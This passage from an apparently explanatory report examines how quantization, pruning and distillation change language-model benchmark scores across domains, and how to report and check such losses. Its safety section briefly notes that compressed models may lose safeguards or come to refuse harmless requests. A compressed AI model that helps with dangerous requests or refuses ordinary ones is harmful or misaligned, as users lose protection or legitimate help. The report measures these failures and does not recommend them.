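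The reasons that domain scores correlate may no longer apply after a model is compressed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the general factor. The first is that a single ability governs performance on very different tasks, and the second is that models have many separate abilities, which developers all work on because customers want models that can do everything. In its data, the first component explained about half the variance. A much smaller second component separated out models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the second explanation.

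If that explanation is right, nothing forces compression to damage all the abilities together. Deleting R1's science-only experts, for example, mainly hurt its GPQA score. Dong and colleagues also ranked the experts by gating scores alone and deleted those important for only one of three domains, with these changes in points:

| Experts removed | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
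| Important only for mathematics | −9.75 | +1.95 | −1.72 |
| Important only for coding | +1.59 | −7.64 | +0.81 |
| Important only for science | +2.25 | −2.25 | −11.82 |

The largest loss was always in the domain whose experts had been removed. The mathematics loss is the least certain because it was measured on only 30 problems, but the science loss is too large to be due to chance.

Their comparison of pruning methods shows the same problem. It includes an all-domain version of R1, made by keeping the experts that the router selected most often. This version scored 21.33% on AIME 2024, compared with 75.94% for the main version, but its 62.14% on FinanceIQ was 4 points higher. Someone choosing a model for a bank from the mathematics scores alone would therefore have picked the one that did worse on finance.

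Quantization can also damage one ability much more than others. In *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, Lee, Park and colleagues quantized Llama-3.1-405B to 4 bits with AWQ and ran it on two sets of six tests. On the older set, the model's average score rose 0.31 points. On the newer set, it fell 5.04 points, almost entirely because the instruction-following score fell from 76.18% to 47.52%. The scores for science and difficult mathematics rose slightly.

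### When fewer tests might be enough

The best evidence for skipping domains comes from mild compression of large models, but a tester can't tell from the number of bits which versions are safe. When Lee and colleagues stored Llama-3.1-70B in FP8, an 8-bit format, none of the 12 scores fell by more than half a point, and with AWQ at 4 bits, none fell by more than 2 points. Any three of those tests would have led to the right conclusion. But another 8-bit version of the same model, made with GPTQ, lost 13.67 points on GPQA while its score on difficult mathematics rose slightly.

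Model size explains only part of the correlation between test scores. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In the experiments by von Rad and colleagues, compression usually damaged reasoning more than knowledge, so a tester could run the reasoning tests first as an early warning. The pruned R1 is an exception, since it kept 96% of its average mathematics score but only 71% of its FinanceIQ score.

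To settle whether a few tests are enough, researchers would need to analyze the changes caused by compression instead of the raw scores. They could make at least 50 compressed versions of one original model, using different methods, strengths and calibration sets, and test each version in every domain. For each domain, they would subtract the original's result from each version's, preferably on the ability scale so that easy and hard tests are comparable. A factor analysis of these differences would show whether losses in different domains tend to occur together.

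The analysis should focus on versions close to the original, because including badly damaged ones would make every domain correlate with every other just because some versions had lost almost everything. The most useful check would be to predict the loss in one domain from the losses in the other five, using versions left out of the analysis. If the error was nearly always smaller than the margin, and the result held for other originals, testers could safely skip that domain. Each version would need enough questions per domain, because noise in the scores would hide real correlations between small losses.

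### How to report the result

Until such data show otherwise, a report should include every domain, with the largest loss first and the average last. This is how the all-domain version of R1 would look with a 3-point margin:

| Domain | Loss in points | 95% interval | Is the loss under 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 24.2 | 21.3 to 27.0 | No |
| Agent tasks | 6.3 | −1.6 to 14.2 | Uncertain |
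| Coding | 5.7 | −1.7 to 13.1 | Uncertain |
| Mathematics | 2.6 | −7.1 to 12.2 | Uncertain |
| Medicine | 1.5 | 0.0 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Science | 0.6 | −5.8 to 6.9 | Uncertain |
| Average of the six domains | 6.8 | 4.1 to 9.5 | No |

The intervals use Wang's rule, with the average of the two models' scores as p. Because the rule is for a single run, the intervals are probably too wide for scores averaged over several runs. A full report would also give both models' scores, the number of questions and runs, and the share of unreadable answers in each domain.

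The largest of six measured losses tends to overstate the true loss in that domain, because it may be the largest partly by chance. Widening each interval to allow for six comparisons corrects for this. The widened interval for finance is a loss of 20 to 28 points, so the conclusion is the same.

The average has a narrower interval than five of the six domain scores, so it can reveal a small loss across many domains even when no single test could detect it. It belongs at the end because it can't show where the loss is. A summary of the table could read: "The pruned model lost 24 points in finance, its worst domain, and met the 3-point margin only in medicine; its average loss was 7 points."

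## Compare with known losses and test what the suite leaves out

Anyone judging a compression claim can compare it with the losses other researchers have measured in studies of similar methods. A one-point loss is ordinary for a model with 4-bit weights, but it would be very surprising for a small model with half its individual weights set to zero. Some of these studies also tested abilities that the example suite's six domains leave out, such as recalling facts without answer options and refusing harmful requests.

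### Losses from quantization

Liu and colleagues quantized distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and averaged their scores on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME-120, which combines four years of AIME problems. These are the changes in points for the Qwen-based models, with the best method for each setting:

| Parameters | 8-bit weights and activations | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
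|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +1.0 | −1.4 | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| 7 billion | +0.9 | +0.6 | −4.5 | −10.4 |
| 14 billion | +1.0 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| 32 billion | +0.6 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that 8-bit weights and activations are lossless, 4-bit weights are nearly lossless, and 3-bit weights are risky. Two of the four losses at 4 bits exceed the researchers' 1-point limit for "lossless", but such small differences can't be confirmed from this data. Every AIME-120 score is a multiple of 1/120, which suggests that each model was run only once. If so, by Wang's rule, chance alone could change the 7-billion-parameter model's average by about 2.6 points.

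Picking the best method by its test score also makes the losses look smaller. Another 8-bit method lowered the smallest model's score by 4.4 points, and the choice of method can make a much larger difference. When the researchers stored the 7-billion-parameter model's record of earlier tokens at 4 bits, one method lowered its average from 63.3% to 61.6% and another lowered it to 6.3%. Anyone judging a compressed model therefore needs to know the method as well as the number of bits.

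The loss also depends on the test. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores with 3-bit weights, using AWQ:

| Test | Original | 3-bit | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-120 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 15.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4% | 25.4% | 10.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.6% | 89.8% | 4.8 |
| GSM8K | 91.4% | 89.0% | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 48.5% | 1.5 |

Liu and colleagues say that hard mathematics tests lose up to four times as many points as easy ones. Here, AIME-120 lost six times as many as GSM8K. Part of the difference comes from the starting scores. In the simple exam model used earlier, the drops on AIME-120 and MATH-500 correspond to almost the same loss of ability (0.65 and 0.69), but MATH-500 lost fewer points because its score started near the maximum. GPQA doesn't fit the pattern, because it is hard for this model but lost the fewest points. Its answer options may have hidden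 some of the damage, and with 198 questions the true loss could easily be several points larger.

### How far DeepSeek-R1 itself can be quantized

Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, tested the full DeepSeek-R1 at much lower precision. They used public versions whose expert weights, 88% of the total, take an average of 2.51, 1.73 or 1.58 bits. FOLIO tests logic, Temporal Sequences asks when events could have happened, and MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts:

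| Version of R1 | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 76.4% | 99.6% | 17% |
| 2.51 bits | 76.7% | 77.8% | 100.0% | 17% |
| 1.73 bits | 66.7% | 78.3% | 99.6% | 15% |
| 1.58 bits | 66.7% | 75.4% | 94.0% | 14% |

The 2.51-bit version of R1 did about as well as the original, although the much smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested lost 3 to 11 points at 3 bits. However, each version of R1 had a single run, and only the 1.58-bit version's loss on Temporal Sequences is clearly larger than the noise.

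R1's size probably helps, and so does the quantization method, which keeps the more sensitive weights at higher precision. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, Zhang and colleagues found that rounding a single matrix in the last layer to 3 bits lowered the average score on the three reasoning tests by 16.3 points, though that matrix holds 0.7% of the weights. They also quantized the same model to 3 bits with AWQ, then restored about 2% of the weights to 16 bits, which raised the average from 46.0% to 52.6%.

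The model's family and training matter too. Von Rad and colleagues quantized two ordinary models to 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell from 30.2% to 22.0% with AWQ and 19.8% with GPTQ, while Qwen2.5-7B lost about 3 points with either method. Zhang and colleagues found that the small Llama-based model distilled from R1 lost 7 points on average with 4-bit GPTQ, but the 70-billion-parameter one lost less than 1. A claim that 4-bit weights are nearly lossless is therefore less convincing for a small Llama model than for a large one.

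Liu and colleagues compared two models of the same size at 3 bits. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120, and the distilled Qwen model lost 10. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning produces more specialized skills that small disturbances damage more easily. DeepSeek also trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so results from its distilled versions could underestimate R1's losses at the same precision. But two models aren't enough to establish that reinforcement learning increases the losses, and R1's greater size should reduce them.

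### Losses from pruning

Pruning half of a model can have very different effects, depending on what is removed:

| Model | What researchers removed | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Half the individual weights | AIME 2024 | 65.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Half the individual weights | MATH-500 | 75.6% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half the individual weights | MATH-500 | 30.2% | 8.4% |
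| DeepSeek-R1 | Half the experts, chosen for all six domains | AIME 2024 | 77.1% | 75.9% |

The first three rows, from Zhang and colleagues and von Rad and colleagues, use SparseGPT, which sets individual weights to zero and adjusts the others to compensate. The last row is from the example study. Lasby and colleagues report similar results for their expert-pruning method, REAP. Removing half the experts with REAP lowered the code generation performance of two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, by at most 2%.

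Expert pruning probably does less damage on these tests because each token skips most of the experts. If pruning removes none of the experts a token uses, the layer's calculation stays the same, whereas zeroing half the weights changes it for every token. The models also differ in size, and the expert-pruning studies used examples similar to the tests to choose which experts to keep. REAP's results for Qwen3-30B, described earlier, show that expert pruning can badly damage other abilities.

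The choice of calibration data also explains some of the loss from weight pruning. When Von Rad and colleagues switched from general web text to mathematics and science problems, their pruned Llama model's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%. Some of those problems came from GSM8K, so part of the gain may reflect exposure to the test's format. The same switch did not significantly improve their quantized models.

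Removing weights in a regular pattern lowers accuracy more than removing them without one, but it can make a model faster. In the common 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighboring weights are zero, and some chips can skip them. Qwen2.5-7B pruned this way scored only 6.8% on MATH-500. The pattern raised the Llama model's throughput by about 75%, compared with only 2% when half the weights were zeroed without a pattern. Neither method saved memory in the researchers' setup, because the software still stored the zeros. Quantizing the Llama model's weights to 4 bits reduced its size from 15.0 GB to 5.4 GB and lowered accuracy much less.

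Another way to reduce the number of experts is to merge several into one. Earlier researchers found that merging beat pruning on multiple-choice tests, but Lasby and colleagues found pruning was better when a model had to write code, mathematical solutions or stories. Suppose the router gives expert A 90% of the weight for one token and 10% for another, with the rest going to expert B. A merged expert that is half A and half B matches neither mix. After pruning, the router can still weight each remaining expert separately. A suite made up mostly of multiple-choice tests could therefore favor the wrong compression method.

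### Losses from distillation

Distillation losses depend heavily on the student's starting model. The R1-distilled models based on Llama-70B and Qwen-32B scored 65.6% and 64.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.3% for R1. DeepSeek made them by training already capable models on 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning.

Von Rad and colleagues tested student models that other researchers had made by cutting down an original model and retraining what was left. Two students came from Llama-3.1-8B, one with narrower layers and one with half the layers removed. On the knowledge test MMLU, the narrower student scored 58.0% and the one with fewer layers scored 60.9%, close to the original's 61.4%. On the math test GSM8K, the original scored 76.8%, the narrower student 51.6% and the one with fewer layers 30.0%. A student made from Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.5% on MMLU, compared with the original's 71.8%,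 but only 15.8% on MATH-500, compared with 75.6%.

A distilled model that nearly matches its original on multiple-choice knowledge tests is therefore not unusual. The same result on difficult mathematics needs more explanation, such as a student model that was already strong before distillation or a large amount of reasoning data.

### Losses on agent tasks

The main comparison for agent tasks is *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), which is by a different group from the example study. Dong, Tang and colleagues tested 15 models on their benchmark, ACBench. They report that 4-bit quantization lowers performance by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

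The real-world part has 270 tasks in five environments, including text adventures, simulated science experiments and tools for looking up information. Its progress score gives credit for partly completed tasks. These are the tool-use scores for two models and their average progress over the five environments:

| Model | Version | Tool use | Real-world progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 70.0% | 26.5% |
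| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit, AWQ | 70.1% | 26.6% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | Original | 72.2% | 17.0% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.8% | 17.8% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 4-bit, AWQ | 68.6% | 16.1% |

Of the four quantized versions, only Qwen2.5-7B with GPTQ lost close to 10% of its progress score. The other three changed by about 6% or less, some up and some down. The 10% to 15% figure is a reason to test a compressed agent on realistic work, but there were too few tasks and the scores were too low for it to be a reliable estimate of the agent's loss.

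The small loss on workflows also has a large exception. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.69 out of 1 at full precision and with AWQ, but only 0.36 with GPTQ. The smaller and larger Qwen2.5 models had no such problem with GPTQ, so that quantized version may have been faulty.

Pruning harmed tool use more, especially when the model had to write its plan in JSON, a strict machine-readable format. After 2:4 pruning with SparseGPT, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.2% on planning in ordinary text but 6.1% in JSON, while the unpruned model scored about 67% in both. A tester who saw only the JSON score might conclude that the pruned model could no longer plan.

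### Recall of facts

Zhang and colleagues tested recall by asking 100 MuSiQue questions without giving the model answer options or documents. They ran the Llama-based 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with more and more of its weights set to zero:

| Weights set to zero | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 12% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 14% | 63.3% |
| 40% | 6% | 56.7% |
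| 50% | 6% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% |

The recall score dropped by half at a level of pruning that left most of the mathematics score intact. At 50% pruning, though, the mathematics score had fallen by a larger share than the recall score. The table supports the conclusion that recall fails at lower levels of pruning than mathematics does. It gives less support to Zhang and colleagues' broader conclusion that pruning damages knowledge more than reasoning.

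Von Rad and colleagues concluded the opposite, that compression damages reasoning more than knowledge. But they tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and a model may recognize an answer it can no longer produce. If so, their finding would apply to recognizing answers and would not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding about recalling them.

Zhang and colleagues recommend quantization for tasks that depend on knowledge, because it keeps the same number of weights. That advice holds at 4 bits, where the 70-billion-parameter model still got 10% to 12% of the MuSiQue questions right, compared with 13.3% at full precision. At 3 bits with GPTQ, it got only 4.7% right with the same number of weights, so accuracy doesn't depend only on how many weights a model has.

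MuSiQue is an imperfect test of recall because its questions require combining facts, so a wrong answer may come from poor reasoning. It is also too hard for small models. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models distilled from R1 got none of the questions right even before further compression, so the test couldn't show whether that compression made them worse. A better test for a hospital or bank would ask for single facts from its own field, both common and rare, without offering answer choices.

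### Long inputs and outputs

The longest inputs in the example suite are probably a few pages. ACBench includes questions about documents and tests of finding hidden facts, with texts of up to 40,000 tokens, but some of its results are hard to interpret because the original models did so badly. On questions about long stories, InternLM2.5-7B rose from 0% at full precision to 25.1% after 4-bit quantization with AWQ. On questions that combine several documents, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.8% to 54.5% with GPTQ. The researchers attribute such gains to quantization, but a fault in how they ran the original models is a much more likely cause.

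In the hidden-fact test, the researchers place one fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. They report that both quantization and pruning made this harder, although the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B held up remarkably well over the full 40,000 tokens. Pruned versions of InternLM2.5-7B got worse beyond about 20,000 tokens.

Their test of very long outputs has more believable baselines. Qwen2.5-7B's scores on GSM8K and MMLU questions in this format were:

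| Version | GSM8K, long format | MMLU, long format |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| Half the weights removed, Wanda | 35.0% | 57.5% |

Both 4-bit versions lost far more on GSM8K than models of this size usually do when they answer one question at a time. The GPTQ version also lost 27 points on MMLU, and InternLM2.5-7B lost even more with GPTQ. The short calibration texts may be part of the reason, since GPTQ adjusts the weights to fit these texts and they were only 512 tokens long. Liu and colleagues found AWQ less sensitive to the choice of calibration text. A tester could check this explanation by quantizing the model again with longer texts.

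### Other languages

Von Rad and colleagues used Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 languages. They compared how much of its score Llama-3.1-8B kept in high-resource languages, which have a lot of training text, and in low-resource ones:

| Method | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, AWQ | 96% | 99% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 87% | 92% |
| Half the weights removed, SparseGPT | 83% | 79% |
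| Half the weights removed, Wanda | 75% | 67% |
| Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 54% | 59% |

Low-resource languages showed no consistent extra loss. This result is fairly convincing for quantization but not for heavy pruning. The 2:4 pruned version averaged 31% across all the languages, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the languages can keep similar shares of their original scores even if the model has lost nearly all its ability on the test.

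English scores may still be a poor guide to other languages. With GPTQ, the same model lost almost nothing on the English MMLU but fell from 56.0% to 49.3% on the multilingual set. The two tests use different questions, so language may not be the only cause. These experiments didn't involve removing experts, so they don't show whether the pruned DeepSeek-R1 lost its ability in Chinese.

### Confidence

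A compressed model can be right as often as the original but give less warning when it is wrong. *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) measures something close to this in 12 models, using multiple-choice questions with six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above".

The method, conformal prediction, turns the model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. For each task, the researchers use 1,000 questions to find a cutoff that the correct option's probability reaches on 90% of them. They then count how many options reach that cutoff on each of another 1,000 questions. If the cutoff is 12% and the model gives three options at least that probability, the set has three answers. Larger sets mean more uncertainty. The published results average the results of this rule with those of a similar one that adds up the probabilities of the most likely options.

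| Model | Compression | Accuracy before and after | Average set size before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B | 4-bit weights, AWQ | 60.7%, 59.7% | 2.60, 2.80 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4-bit weights, AWQ | 66.3%, 67.6% | 2.45, 2.53 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 4-bit weights, AWQ | 77.6%, 75.1% | 1.92, 2.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4-bit weights, AWQ | 70.4%, 69.6% | 2.68, 2.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | Half the weights removed, SparseGPT | 70.4%, 64.1% | 2.68, 2.73 |

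With 4-bit weights, uncertainty usually changed little, though it sometimes grew even when accuracy didn't fall. The pruned Qwen3-8B, by contrast, lost 6 points of accuracy with hardly any increase in uncertainty. Quantizing the activations to 4 bits as well did much more harm, especially in small models. With one such method, the average set grew from 3.09 to 5.65 of the six options for Llama-2 7B, but only from 2.17 to 2.54 for the 70B version.

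These results are weak evidence about the confidence a user sees. The researchers find a new cutoff for each compressed model, which can correct for overconfidence caused by compression. They also read the probabilities before the model writes any reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 reasons first and might then output a statement such as "90% sure".

A tester can measure stated confidence by asking for a probability with each answer. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. With a stated probability of 70% for every answer, its Brier score is 0.21. With 90%, the score is 0.25, which is worse although the answers are the same.

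### Safety

Von Rad and colleagues combined three measures into one safety score: resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, refusing harmful requests, and not refusing harmless ones that only sound dangerous. These are the percentages of the original's score that each version kept:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, AWQ | 98% | 93% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 84% | 87% |
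| Half the weights removed, Wanda | 101% | 77% |
| Half the weights removed, SparseGPT | 101% | 78% |
| Distillation | 84% to 86% | 72% |

They describe safety as generally robust to compression, but several of these losses are large. The methods that best preserved performance also did not always preserve safety. For example, GPTQ left Qwen2.5-7B with 99% of its reasoning score but 87% of its safety score.

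A high safety score can also be misleading. The pruned Llama models' safety scores did not fall, although the models had lost much of their ability to reason. A badly damaged model may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful answers of any kind. The combined score also can't show whether a model has started to help with dangerous requests or to refuse reasonable ones, so a tester should report these two failures separately.

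Expert pruning could also weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. The example study's calibration sets contain no such requests, so the method had no direct basis for keeping experts that matter mainly for refusing them. Neither the example study nor von Rad and colleagues tested refusals in a model with deleted experts.

### What the extra tests would cost

Most of these gaps are cheap to fill. The estimates below assume that a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens per answer, which a small pilot can check. They are for one run, and both models have to take each test:

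| Ability | Test to add | Approximate cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,000 factual questions without options or documents | 2 million output tokens |
| Long inputs | 200 questions about texts of 30,000 tokens | 6 million input tokens and 0.4 million output tokens |
| Other languages | 1,000 questions in each language the users speak, such as translated suite questions | 2 million output tokens per language, plus translation checks |
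| Stated confidence | A request for a probability after each answer in the existing suite | One more short response per question |
| Safety | 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that sound dangerous | 2 million output tokens, a model to grade them, and a person to read a sample |
| Realistic agent work | 50 tasks based on the company's own failures | Several days of staff time to write and check the tasks |

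A tester with a fixed token budget could run AIME 16 times instead of 32 and use the nearly 5 million tokens this saves to test recall and safety.

A company that wants DeepSeek-R1 to write short programs can skip most of these tests, but a hospital would need to test at least recall, stated confidence and safety. A thousand questions are enough to check for a 3-point loss if the original and compressed models' results differ on about 10% of them.

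### When a result looks too good

A reader judging a claim should first find the closest result in these studies, one with the same method and similar compression, model size and test difficulty. If the claimed loss is much smaller, the reader should check for faulty settings, noise or leakage before crediting the method.

The original model's score is the easiest thing to check. If it is well below what others have measured for the same model on the same test, the compressed version may look good only by comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that R1 at 2.51 bits scored slightly higher than the full model, but they ran the quantized versions themselves and used DeepSeek's online service for the original. In the first version of their paper, they say the service often returned empty responses, so they had to repeat requests, and they suspect its security mechanisms lowered the original's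 score.

Noise could also explain this result, since the difference on AIME 2024 is a single problem. If a claimed result is too large to be noise, the judge can ask for the calibration and training data and check them for leakage.

Suppose a vendor removes half of R1's experts and reports no loss on LiveCodeBench. That result is better than the example study's 2.2-point loss after pruning for coding, but close enough to REAP's results to be believable. If the vendor also reports no loss in finance, medicine and agent tasks for the same model, the claim goes well beyond what these studies found. A better pruning method could explain it, but the judge should ask for the saved responses and run new questions in each domain before accepting the claim.
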